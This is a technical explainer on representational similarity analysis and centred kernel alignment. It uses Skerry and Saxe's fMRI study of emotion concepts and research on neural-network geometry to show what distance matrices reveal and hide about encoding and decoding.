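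Before analyzing brain data, Skerry and Saxe tested how well the ratings alone could identify the emotion in a story. When people read a story and chose among the twenty emotions, they picked the intended one 65% of the time. A classifier given only the 38 ratings of a new story got 57%. It did worse when given the six basic emotions instead, or valence and arousal, although both were well above the 5% expected by chance. Saxe recalled that Skerry tended to be impressed by how much the list captured, while she wondered what they had failed to think of.

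For the brain data, they computed an RDM for each person and region and compared it with the models using tau-a. The average fits were as follows:

| Model RDM | Dorsomedial prefrontal | Middle medial prefrontal |
|---|---|---|
| 38 event features | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Valence and arousal | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Six basic emotions | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| How often people confuse the emotions | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| All emotions equally distinct | 0.02 | 0.01 |
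| Word frequencies in the stories | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reading ease | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Complexity of the sentences | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Rated intensity | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The last six rows are controls. The event features might have fit best merely because they separate the twenty emotions better than the other two theories do. If so, a model in which all emotions are equally distinct should fit at least as well, and so should one based on people's confusions between emotions, but neither did. The confusions are the more convincing control because the equal-distances model can raise its tau-a score only by predicting that an emotion's patterns from two halves of the data are closer to each other than to those of other emotions. It ties all the remaining distances. The other controls address wording, difficulty and the button press, which varied with intensity.

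In both regions, the event features fit the data significantly better than all eight alternatives at the 5% level, though sometimes only narrowly. The closest comparison was with sentence complexity in the middle medial area (*p* = 0.048). The event features also fit best in most other regions that people use to think about other minds, but there they were not significantly better than every alternative.

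The exception was the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, lower on the same surface of the brain, where word frequency fitted best. The region can still carry information about emotion. In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* (Ma and Kragel, 2026), people followed gradual changes of emotion in morphing faces and sequences of phrases. Activity in the ventromedial area depended on the direction of movement through the space of valence and arousal, in a cycle that repeated every 60 degrees. The tasks were very different, and a signal that depends on the direction of change need not show up in the distances between patterns for separate stories.

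### How to read a correlation of 0.08

The fit of 0.08 and the lead of 0.02 or 0.03 over the rival theories are small largely because the data for individuals are noisy. When Skerry and Saxe compared the event features with the group's RDM for the dorsomedial area, tau-a rose to 0.28. The region's RDMs from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.178, so a theory of emotion should not be expected to predict one person's RDM much better than that.

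These small differences can be reliable because the test compares the models within each person. Somebody who moved a lot in the scanner will have low fits for every model, and subtracting one model's fit from another's removes much of this variation between people. In the dorsomedial area, the event features fit better than the basic emotions (*p* = 0.002) and better than valence and arousal (*p* = 0.005).

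How much the advantage matters depends on the noise ceiling. If the ceiling were 0.10, a lead of 0.03 would be nearly a third of what any model could achieve, and the event features would have little left to explain. If it were 0.30, the same lead would be a tenth, and all three theories would be missing most of the structure. The *p*-values measure only how reliable the lead is, not whether it is large. They were also calculated with only the people treated as a random sample, so the simulation by Schütt and colleagues suggests caution about whether the ranking would hold for a new set of emotions or stories.

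### Does a theory gain from having more dimensions?

The theory with the most dimensions won, but Saxe told her students that if they remembered one thing about dissimilarity matrices, it should be that a theory's number of dimensions "does nothing for you" in the fit. In ordinary regression, the extra dimensions would be an unfair advantage, because a model with 38 adjustable weights can fit any twenty data points perfectly, provided the features are not redundant.

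For model RDMs that the researcher fixes in advance, she is right. Whether a theory has two dimensions or 38, the researcher reduces it to one distance per pair before looking at the brain data, and nothing in the model can then adjust to them. Extra dimensions can even hurt. Suppose a theory about the four stories says that valence and intensity matter equally. It predicts a squared distance of 1 for stories that differ in one feature and 2 for stories that differ in both. Its Pearson correlation with the measured distances is 0.69, well below the 0.97 for valence alone, although the patterns really do encode both features. The theory has the right features in the wrong proportions. (With tau-a, the two models tie at 0.53.)

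The obvious remedy is to estimate the proportions from the data. If *f*ᵢₖ is the value of feature *k* for item *i*, the model becomes

*d*²ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *w*ₖ (*f*ᵢₖ − *f*ⱼₖ)², with every *w*ₖ ≥ 0,

which is a weighted sum of the RDMs for the single features. With features coded as 0 or 1, a weight of 16 for valence and 4 for intensity reproduces all six distances exactly. But now each additional feature brings another adjustable weight, and a model with many weights can also fit noise. Saxe's rule no longer applies.

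It also fails if the researcher makes choices after seeing the fits. Trying twelve layers of a network and reporting the best one is a form of fitting, and so is dropping features that seem to lower a theory's correlation. Skerry and Saxe avoided this problem by taking their 38 features from earlier theories and not adjusting the list to improve the fit.

Fitting can still be worthwhile, since few theories specify how many neurons respond to each feature or how voxels combine the neurons' activity. Schütt and colleagues simulated fMRI data from individual layers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and tested whether RSA could identify the layer. Analyses that ignored how voxels average over neighbouring units, or over different features, systematically picked the wrong layer. Models that could adapt to the averaging did better.

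Fitted models have to be tested on new data, which in RSA means holding out whole items rather than individual distances, because the distance between jealousy and pride depends on the same jealousy pattern as every other distance that involves jealousy. Schütt and colleagues hold out people as well. They fit the weights to the distances among one set of items in one group of people, then predict the distances among the remaining items in the remaining people. They compute the noise ceiling from the same held-out distances.

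This leaves little data for fitting and testing. With twenty emotions, their rule of thumb gives three groups, say of seven, seven and six. Only distances within a group are ever used for testing, which is 21 + 21 + 15 = 57 of the 190. Each round of fitting estimates up to 38 weights from 78 or 91 distances.

Fitted weights don't always improve the match on new stimuli. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) fitted weights to match sets of features from vision models to brain responses to 55 city scenes, using half of the scenes for fitting and the other half for testing. The average correlation was 0.092, compared with 0.175 for a control that simplified the features in the same way without using the brain data. The weights helped for only one of sixteen sets of features.

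Even when weights improve a model's fit to new data, they may not help identify the right theory. In the simulations in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025), learning how each feature contributes to each voxel usually improved the fit of the model that had generated the data. It also improved the fit of a rival model with a wrong feature, so choosing between them did not become consistently easier.

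### Which feature made the account win?

Skerry and Saxe's result favours a list of 38 features over two shorter lists, but it doesn't show which of the 38 mattered. Perhaps a handful produced the better fit and the rest made little difference, or perhaps the list fit better because it covers valence together with a few social facts that the shorter lists leave out. The list does include features close to valence, such as how pleasant the event was.

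To get closer to specific features, Skerry and Saxe first used the behavioural ratings to pick out ten that each captured something the others did not. Because they did not use the brain data to choose the features, the shorter list was still a fixed model. It fitted about as well as the full one, with 0.08 in the dorsomedial area, as before, and 0.05 instead of 0.06 in the middle medial area. Saxe took this to mean that the ten features captured most of what the 38 did, but said she did not believe that people's knowledge of emotions has exactly ten or exactly 38 dimensions.

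They then built a separate RDM for each of the ten features and correlated each one with the RDMs of different brain regions. The relative fits of the features differed between the dorsomedial area and the right temporoparietal junction (*p* = 0.036), which suggests that the two regions emphasise different aspects of an event. They found no such difference between the middle medial area and the junction.

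This follow-up again tested one feature at a time, so correlated features were again a problem. If events that somebody caused on purpose also tend to damage relationships, an RDM for intention can fit a region that encodes only the damage. A model RDM also depends on how the items are described, and Skerry and Saxe doubt that a list of features is the right kind of description. For example, swearing to keep to a diet and then eating a whole cake feels very different from eating the cake and then swearing to diet. They suggest that future models should represent the order of an event's parts and what caused what.

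## What a distance matrix keeps and what it discards

A researcher can work out from the distances in an RDM alone how well a linear decoder would read any feature of the items. But the researcher can't tell from the distances which units respond to what, or which property of the items brings two patterns close together. So Skerry and Saxe had to build a separate RDM for each feature to find out which features mattered.

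### From distances to inner products and back

Put the patterns in a matrix **X** with one row per item and one column per unit, and subtract each unit's average over the items. The cloud of points is then centred on zero. The inner product of two patterns is what you get by multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the results, and the matrix **K** = **XX**ᵀ contains the inner product of every pair. Multiplying out the squared distance between items *i* and *j* gives

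*d*²ᵢⱼ = (**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ)·(**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ) = *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ,

so **K** determines all the distances. For the four stories, whose patterns are already centred, **K** is:

| | Negative-intense | Negative-mild | Positive-intense | Positive-mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative-intense | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| Negative-mild | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| Positive-intense | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| Positive-mild | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

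The squared distance between the two negative stories, for example, is 5 + 5 − 2 × 3 = 4, as in the RDM.

To reverse the conversion, we subtract the row and column averages from each squared distance, add the average of the whole table, and multiply the result by −½. In the example all these averages are 10, so each entry becomes −½(*d*² − 10), and the squared distances 0, 4, 16 and 20 become 5, 3, −3 and −5. The two matrices therefore contain equivalent information, as Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen point out.

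### Equal distances, equal probes

Ridge regression is a common way to train a linear probe. The researcher writes the feature as a list **y** with one number per item, such as −1 for negative stories and +1 for positive ones, and chooses the weights that minimise

‖**y** − **Xw**‖² + *λ*‖**w**‖².

The first term is the sum of the squared errors. The second penalises large weights, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

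**w** = (**X**ᵀ**X** + *λ***I**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ**y**.

Because (**X**ᵀ**X** + *λ***I**)**X**ᵀ and **X**ᵀ(**XX**ᵀ + *λ***I**) are the same matrix, the weights can also take the form **w** = **X**ᵀ(**K** + *λ***I**)⁻¹**y**. The probe's scores for the items are then

**Xw** = **K**(**K** + *λ***I**)⁻¹**y**.

The patterns now appear only through **K**. If two representations have the same **K**, ridge regression gives every item the same score in both, whatever the labels. This also holds for items left out of training, because each one's score is a weighted sum of its inner products with the training items, and those are entries of the **K** matrix for the full set.

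In the example, the probe returns the valence labels multiplied by 16/(16 + *λ*) and the intensity labels multiplied by 4/(4 + *λ*). With *λ* = 4, the scores are ±0.8 for valence and ±0.5 for intensity, so the penalty shrinks the scores for the weaker feature more. For the labelling that groups positive-intense with negative-mild, which no linear decoder can read, every score is 0.

The result also holds for support vector machines and for logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, but not for probes trained to use only a few units, because the distances don't determine which units carry a feature.

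### Turning a distance into an accuracy

Distances also determine how well a decoder copes with noise, provided the noise is simple. Suppose that each reading of a story adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every unit, independently and equally for all stories. To tell two stories apart, the best decoder picks the one whose true pattern is nearer to the reading. Only the noise along the line through the two patterns matters, and its standard deviation is also *σ*. If the patterns are a distance *d* apart, the decision boundary lies *d*/2 from each, so the decoder goes wrong only when the noise pushes a reading more than *d*/2 towards the other story. With both stories equally likely, its accuracy is

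Φ(*d*/2*σ*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

With *σ* = 2, a decoder can distinguish stories that differ only in valence (*d* = 4) with 84% accuracy (Φ(1)). Accuracy is 69% (Φ(0.5)) for stories that differ only in intensity (*d* = 2) and 87% for stories that differ in both.

Accuracy levels off as the distance grows. At a distance of 6*σ* it is 99.9%, and moving the patterns twice as far apart adds almost nothing. So two systems can have quite different RDMs and contain practically the same information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) leaves geometry out of the definition of similarity altogether. It counts representations *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ of an input *X* as similar if neither adds information about the input to what the other already provides:

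*I*(*X*; *Z*₂ | *Z*₁) = *I*(*X*; *Z*₁ | *Z*₂) = 0.

By this standard, the noiseless four-story system is equivalent to one in which intensity moves the pattern four steps and valence only two.

The formula needs adjusting when the noise is less simple. If the noise is correlated across units, Mahalanobis distance replaces Euclidean distance. For neurons whose responses vary more when they fire faster, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen suggest first taking the square root of the firing rates. They also describe a case that no such correction solves, in which two stimuli evoke the same average pattern but responses to one vary more than responses to the other. The distance between the average patterns is 0 and a linear decoder performs at chance, but a nonlinear decoder could do better by measuring how far each response falls from the average.

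### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers who compare artificial networks often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that Simon Kornblith and colleagues popularised in 2019. It multiplies the **K** matrices of two systems entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of the matrices:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ *K*ˣᵢⱼ *K*ʸᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ (*K*ˣᵢⱼ)² × Σᵢⱼ (*K*ʸᵢⱼ)²).

The CKA score is 1 if one matrix is a multiple of the other, and it cannot fall below 0. Like RSA, CKA can compare systems with different numbers of units.

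RSA and CKA developed in different research communities, but Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that they are nearly the same. The cosine between two centred RDMs of squared Euclidean distances (the CKA formula with the centred RDMs in place of the **K** matrices) is exactly the CKA score. This is because centring turns squared distances into −2**K**, as shown above, and the factor −2 cancels. The equivalence does not cover RSA with rank correlations such as tau-a.

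Centring makes a large difference when there are few items. Suppose one system places three stories at 1, −1 and 0 along a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 for the first system and 0, 9 and 9 for the second. CKA is 0. The cosine of the uncentred RDMs is 1/3, and Williams reports that no arrangement of three points in a plane can make it lower. The Pearson correlation of the distances, which subtracts only their overall average, is −1. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports how they calculated it. Estimates from small samples can also be biased.

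### What similarity implies about decoding

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give CKA an interpretation in terms of linear decoders. Take two systems that process the same items and invent a target **z**, a list with one number per item. For each system, find the linear readout that aligns best with the target, subject to a penalty on squared weights. The two lists of readouts are proportional to **K**ˣ**z** and **K**ʸ**z**, and their inner product shows how well they agree:

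agreement = **z**ᵀ**K**ˣ**K**ʸ**z**.

Averaging this over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated between items gives the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices, which is the numerator of CKA. Normalizing by the corresponding averages for each system with itself gives CKA. A high score therefore means that the best readouts from the two systems tend to agree on a random target.

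Penalising the size of the readout instead of the weights gives a different measure, based on canonical correlation analysis, which counts strong and weak dimensions equally. Harvey and colleagues also study Procrustes distance, the distance left after rotating and mirroring one set of patterns to fit the other as closely as possible. They prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the readouts. The reverse may not hold when the difference between the two **K** matrices is spread over many dimensions.

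An average over random targets can hide complete disagreement about a particular target. The four-story system has a CKA of 0.97 with a system that has only the first unit and so encodes only valence, yet no probe could read intensity from the second system. For a researcher interested in intensity, the agreement on that target alone, which is 0, is more useful. Harvey and colleagues suggest that comparisons on targets chosen in advance may be useful for testing hypotheses.

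### What rotation hides

If two systems have the same **K**, one set of patterns is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other. Nothing in the distances shows which copy a system uses. For example, turning the rectangle of stories by 45 degrees gives this system:

| Story | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-intense | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| Negative-mild | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| Positive-intense | 2.12 | 0.71 |
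| Positive-mild | 0.71 | 2.12 |

All six distances are unchanged, but each unit now responds to both valence and intensity. Silencing the first unit of the original system erases valence and leaves intensity intact. In the rotated system, silencing either unit leaves valence readable from the sign of the other unit's response, but a linear decoder can no longer read intensity.

A neuroscientist recording from one cell at a time would see two very different systems here. According to Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, ignoring this difference is part of RSA's appeal, because it makes the method equally sensitive to information in a few neurons and information spread over many. The drawback is that RSA can't tell a code with specialised units from one without them.

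Distances also don't show which property produced them. In the table of four stories, the story about the lonely man is negative, while those about the runner and the woman on the bench are positive. If the swimmer is a man, a system that responds only to the character's sex would produce the same large distances as one that encodes valence.

### The case for treating similar geometry as similar encoding

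Many researchers take a close match between two RDMs as evidence that two systems represent the items in similar ways. A version of this argument follows from the algebra. To the extent that the next stage of processing reads a layer or brain area with weighted sums, **K** determines which features it can extract and how easily. Two systems with the same **K** therefore encode the items alike in that sense, even if one consists of neurons and the other of software.

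There is also evidence that a network's geometry reflects how the network was built and trained. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared 35 vision models, all trained on the same set of images. They grouped the models into families by architecture and training method, then tested which similarity measures give higher scores within families than between them. The gap between the two averages was 3.95 standard deviations for RSA and 3.91 for linear CKA, the version described here. Predicting one model's units from another's by unrestricted linear regression separated the families less well.

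A distance matrix can identify which family a system belongs to without revealing how the system works. The algebra covers only the items tested and only the information that later stages could read out. It doesn't show that two systems with similar distances respond to the same properties, or that two systems that do the same job must have similar distances, and researchers have found counterexamples to both.

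### The same function with different distances

Stretching a representation is the simplest way to change its geometry without changing the network's behaviour. If we multiply the second unit in the four-story system by 4 and divide the next layer's weights on that unit by 4, the output stays the same for every input. But the squared distance between stories that differ only in intensity rises from 4 to 64, and the Pearson correlation between the old and new distances is −0.04.

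In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out the extent of this freedom in linear networks with two layers of weights. (This is Andrew Saxe, not Rebecca Saxe of the emotion study.) Such a network computes **W**₂**W**₁**x**. For any invertible matrix **Q**, replacing **W**₁ with **QW**₁ and **W**₂ with **W**₂**Q**⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, but the distances in the hidden layer stay the same only if **Q** is a rotation or reflection. Other changes are possible for inputs irrelevant to the task. Together, these changes allow the hidden layer to have almost any geometry. In a task about items in a hierarchy, the group found weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden patterns form the outline of an elephant. The resulting similarity matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it is related to the hierarchy.

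They did something similar to a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. They changed its hidden activations for 1,024 training images so that together the activations resembled a picture of two elephants, and the network still gave every image in the training set the same label as before. Retraining **W**₂ while keeping **W**₁ fixed can also change the network's function without changing its hidden geometry.

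Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights keeps networks away from solutions like the elephant, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input do not. In their linear networks, weight noise does the least harm to the solutions with the smallest hidden activity and readout weights, and the task completely determines the distances in these solutions. Many training methods favor small weights, which could explain why trained networks often have comparable geometries. Braun and colleagues call this an inductive bias, not a general principle, and say that researchers need to justify relying on it in each case.

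*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can be exactly aligned in a weaker sense and still have a CKA below 1, because one may have rescaled units, duplicate units or redundant features. Once these differences are removed, the same alignment implies a CKA of 1. This suggests comparing networks in a reduced, standard form, though a researcher who has only brain recordings can't easily tell which parts of the neural code are redundant.

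Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found a much less contrived way for distances to change. Suppose four neurons encode a direction, and their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if that angle is more than 90 degrees. The neurons might prefer north, east, south and west, or all four preferences might be rotated by some angle *φ*. For any *φ*, a linear readout can recover the direction exactly.

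If the stimuli are north, east, south and west and the neurons prefer exactly these directions, each stimulus activates one neuron and all pairs have a squared distance of 2. If the ring is turned by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons and shares one of them with each neighbouring direction. The squared distance between neighbouring directions is then 1, while that between opposite directions is still 2. The first RDM looks like four unrelated categories and the second like a circle. In general, turning the ring by *φ* gives neighbouring directions an inner product of sin *φ* cos *φ*, which ranges from 0 to 0.5.

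The RDMs describe the patterns correctly. When the ring is turned by 45 degrees, the patterns for north and south add up to the same total as those for east and west, so no linear decoder can separate the north–south pair from the east–west pair. A linear decoder can separate them when the neurons prefer those four directions. The two codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that both codes allow exactly the same performance on any such task. Whether the difference between the RDMs matters therefore depends on what the system has to do. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call the offset a confound, but say that a researcher may sometimes want to detect it.

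The effect also appears in trained networks. In one experiment, 1,000 small autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) were trained on 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The hidden units came to prefer different rotation angles, with a different offset in each network. The more two networks' offsets differed, the lower their CKA (*r* = −0.91), but the offset had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the images (*r* = 0.03).

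More broadly tuned neurons would largely remove the problem. In the idealised ring, the similarity of neighbouring directions varies by 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen. But training can bring the problem back. In some runs with 15 neurons, the neurons' preferred directions collapsed onto four, and in others a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth call for measures that ignore the symmetry. Designing one generally requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and they say it is unclear how to correct for it otherwise.

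### Similar distances with different codes

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, reorganised a network's units to test whether RSA and CKA would detect the change. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an additional objective that pulls units with the same preferred digit towards the same response profile. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. In the ordinary networks, most units responded in a graded way to several digits, while the altered networks had clusters of units specialised for single digits.

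To measure the change, Bertram and colleagues turned the usual picture around and treated each unit as a point, with its responses to the stimuli as coordinates. Gromov–Wasserstein distance then measures how well the distances within one cloud of units can be matched to those within another. They compared both kinds of network with the ordinary ones, using 20 training runs of each:

| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Networks with digit specialists |
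|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of the units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Measured by RSA and CKA, the altered networks were as similar to ordinary networks as ordinary networks were to one another. The drop in the last row was expected because the additional objective was designed to cluster the units. The differences in behaviour are more informative. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 32% accuracy and the altered ones 28%, a small but statistically significant gap. The altered networks also relied on more separate pathways for different digits.

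In recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues found that a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring RSA and CKA scores close to their maximum. A high score for a whole population may therefore depend on a small part of it. They recommend reporting a comparison of the units alongside any comparison of the items, but don't claim that their method finds the circuits that produce a behaviour.

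As far as anyone knows, both groups of networks in these experiments still recognised digits by their shapes. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) made two networks rely on entirely different properties of the images. They trained the first on ordinary photographs from ten categories, such as dogs and ships, and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. They then chose ten positions in the image plane whose distances from one another mirrored those between the categories. They trained the second network on a copy of the data set in which they had added a single pixel to each photograph, at the position for its category.

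The second network learned to use only the pixel, which the first network ignored. The second network was perfect on images with the pixel and near chance on images without it. Yet on images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the positions of the pixels did not mirror the first network's distances. Dujmović and colleagues call this a "mimic effect". If categories that are close in one property are also close in another, a system that encodes one property will have a similar RDM to a system that encodes the other.

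They repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. This time they arranged small patches to mirror the distances between the monkeys' neural responses. Networks that classified images only by the patch matched the monkeys' RDM as well as networks trained on natural images did.

Because these experiments built the confound from the RDM it was meant to imitate, they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is. Dujmović and colleagues argue that it is likely in ordinary data sets because categories form hierarchies. In shape, in colour and in texture, dogs and cats resemble each other more than either resembles a ship. A network that used only texture could therefore have distances much like those of a brain that used only shape. Comparing several models doesn't help if they all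 rely on properties that are correlated in the chosen images.

As a remedy, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) propose in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* that researchers manipulate the images in ways that a theory suggests. In their experiments, removing the telltale pixel from the test images lowered the RSA score. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment on macaque data that researchers use to rank networks by how well they predict neural responses. They found that much of the networks' success depended on the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects.

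## Sensitivity: which features each method detects, and what a failure to detect means

Researchers call a method sensitive if it can detect that a feature is present, but also if it can distinguish rival theories that both fit the data fairly well. A method can have one ability without the other. In the four-story system, a decoder detects a feature that a model RDM seems to rule out, but it decodes both valence and intensity with perfect accuracy, so its results don't show that valence dominates the geometry.

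### Perfectly decodable, but negatively correlated

The valence model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the measured distances. The table below adds a model for intensity and one for the combined label "exactly one of positive and intense", which applies to the positive-mild and negative-intense stories. As before, each model predicts a distance of 0 for stories that share a label and 1 for stories that don't.

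| Stories differ in | Squared distance | Valence model | Intensity model | "Exactly one" model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity only | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Valence only | 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with the squared distances | | 0.97 | −0.28 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy of the best linear decoder | | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The intensity model has a negative correlation because it predicts identical patterns for stories that differ only in valence, although these are far apart. It also predicts a large distance between stories that differ only in intensity, which are the closest of all. In general, if a change in valence adds *a* to the squared distance and a change in intensity adds *b*, the correlation for intensity is positive only if *b* is more than half of *a*. Without noise, a decoder can read intensity however small *b* is.

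For the combined label, the correlation is negative for any *a* and *b*, because stories that share the label sit at opposite corners of the rectangle. No linear decoder can classify more than three of the four stories correctly. So a model RDM can have a negative correlation with the data both when a linear decoder decodes the feature perfectly and when it can't.

Fitting the three model RDMs together separates the two cases, because intensity keeps its weight of 4 and the combined label gets 0. A researcher could also compare only stories with the same valence. Their squared distance is 4, but would be 0 if the system ignored intensity.

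The patterns contain the combined label, but not in a linear format. All four patterns differ, so anyone who can tell them apart can look up the label in a table. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, use this argument to show that the distances determine nonlinear as well as linear decodability if the noise is Gaussian. A lookup table works only for stories already in it. In this system, a decoder could use a simpler rule and multiply the two units' responses. The product is −2 when exactly one of "positive" and "intense" applies and 2 otherwise, so this decoder would also work for new stories with the same layout.

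### Networks that compute two features equally well

The imbalance between valence and intensity is hypothetical, but similar imbalances arise in ordinary training. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small four-layer network to answer two unrelated questions about lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. Each question had its own output, and the trained network answered both perfectly for new lists.

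The group then examined the last layer before the output. They predicted each unit's activation from the answer to one question and measured how much of the variance this explained in separate data. In a later paper, *Representation biases*, most of the same researchers report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

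This tenfold difference doesn't mean that the network relied less on the hard feature. By shifting the activations in the direction associated with one feature, Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because its two values were closer together.

A linear probe on the whole layer should be able to find both features, since the network's output layer is a linear classifier that does. But researchers often reduce activations to the few directions with the most variance before analysing them. With two directions, the easy feature was still perfectly readable, but the hard one was at chance and stayed there until the analysis included at least four.

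Probes can also pick up an easier feature that correlates with the one of interest. In another experiment, the group trained classifiers on the network's activations to predict a new label equally related to both features. When both features predicted the label well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easier one.

The effect on RSA was more serious. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard question did not look especially similar to one another either. When Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on several tasks each, those trained on the same hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. Relying on RSA scores here would mislead a researcher about which networks do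 the same thing.

The researchers found two main causes of the gap. First, networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier tend to take up more of the variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Second, a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, it can check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it can look for the first without the second and for the second without the first. The intermediate results differ, so networks that give identical answers can have different patterns. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted variance from every combination of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

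The noise ceiling is also harder to interpret when people compute the same feature in different ways, because their data on that feature will differ and the difference will count as noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a model could then reach the ceiling while missing something that everyone's brain computes.

These networks were small and trained on artificial tasks, but the group found related biases in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences, the identity of the noun in a given role explained much more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural. The direction of the bias varies. In some image networks, shape explained more variance than colour even though the networks had learned colour first, and one combination of common training methods produced a slight bias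 towards hard features. The feature that explains the most variance is therefore not necessarily the simplest or the most important.

Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem. The simple network needs only two directions in its last layer to produce its two outputs, and equal weighting would amplify all the others, which are irrelevant to its behaviour.

### Detecting a difference without a classifier

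Many decoding studies use accuracy only to test whether brain patterns differ between two conditions in a group of people. Allefeld and Haynes call classification "an unnecessary detour" for this purpose. They regard it as the right tool when the label of each item matters, as when a brain–computer interface must turn each neural response into the correct movement of a robot arm.

Otherwise, they propose measuring the difference directly with pattern distinctness (*D*), which is the variance a feature explains across the patterns, divided by the noise variance. For two equally common labels, *D* is a quarter of the squared Mahalanobis distance between the average patterns. In the four-story system with a noise standard deviation of 2, *D* is 1 for valence and 0.25 for intensity. The corresponding accuracies, 84% and 69%, make the gap between the two features look much smaller.

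*D* can also measure interactions, such as whether intensity changes the pattern differently in positive stories than in negative ones. In the example, intensity shifts the pattern by the same amount in both, so *D* for the interaction is 0, which agrees with the weight of 0 for the combined label.

How much sensitivity does the detour cost? Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, worked this out for two Gaussian distributions with the same known covariance. The sensitivity of a statistical test is its power, the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. Suppose there are *m* trials per label and *n* units, and the Mahalanobis distance between the labels is Δ. For weak signals and many units, the best possible test has a power of about

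Φ(*m*Δ²/√(8*n*) − *z*),

where *z* is 1.64 if the researcher accepts false alarms 5% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, trained on half of the trials and tested on the other half, has a power of about

Φ(*m*Δ²/√(16π*n*) − *z*).

Both formulas depend on *m*, *n* and Δ in the same way, which surprised the researchers because learning a classifier is harder than detecting a difference. But by these approximations, a test based on accuracy needs about 2.5 times as many trials (a factor of √(2π)) for the same power.

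Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, simulated smaller experiments, with 40 trials and 23 units. Tests that compared the average patterns directly usually detected more of the real differences than tests based on accuracy. One reason is that accuracy is coarse. With 40 test trials, it moves in steps of 2.5 percentage points, and a trial the decoder barely gets right counts as much as one it gets right by a wide margin. Another reason is that cross-validation trains each decoder on only part of the data.

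They then analysed fMRI recordings of about 200 people who heard 20 speech sounds and 20 other sounds. They tested groups of 27 voxels across the brain. A direct test found 1,232 groups whose patterns differed between speech and other sounds. A support vector machine found 441, of which the direct test also found 399.

The simulations mostly involved differences between average patterns, which such direct tests are designed to detect. The tests had no clear advantage when the difference lay in a direction with little noise variance. In that case, the best methods used the estimated covariance matrix without shrinking it towards a simpler one. Rosenblatt and colleagues think that shrinkage, which usually helps when data are scarce, masked the signal in that direction.

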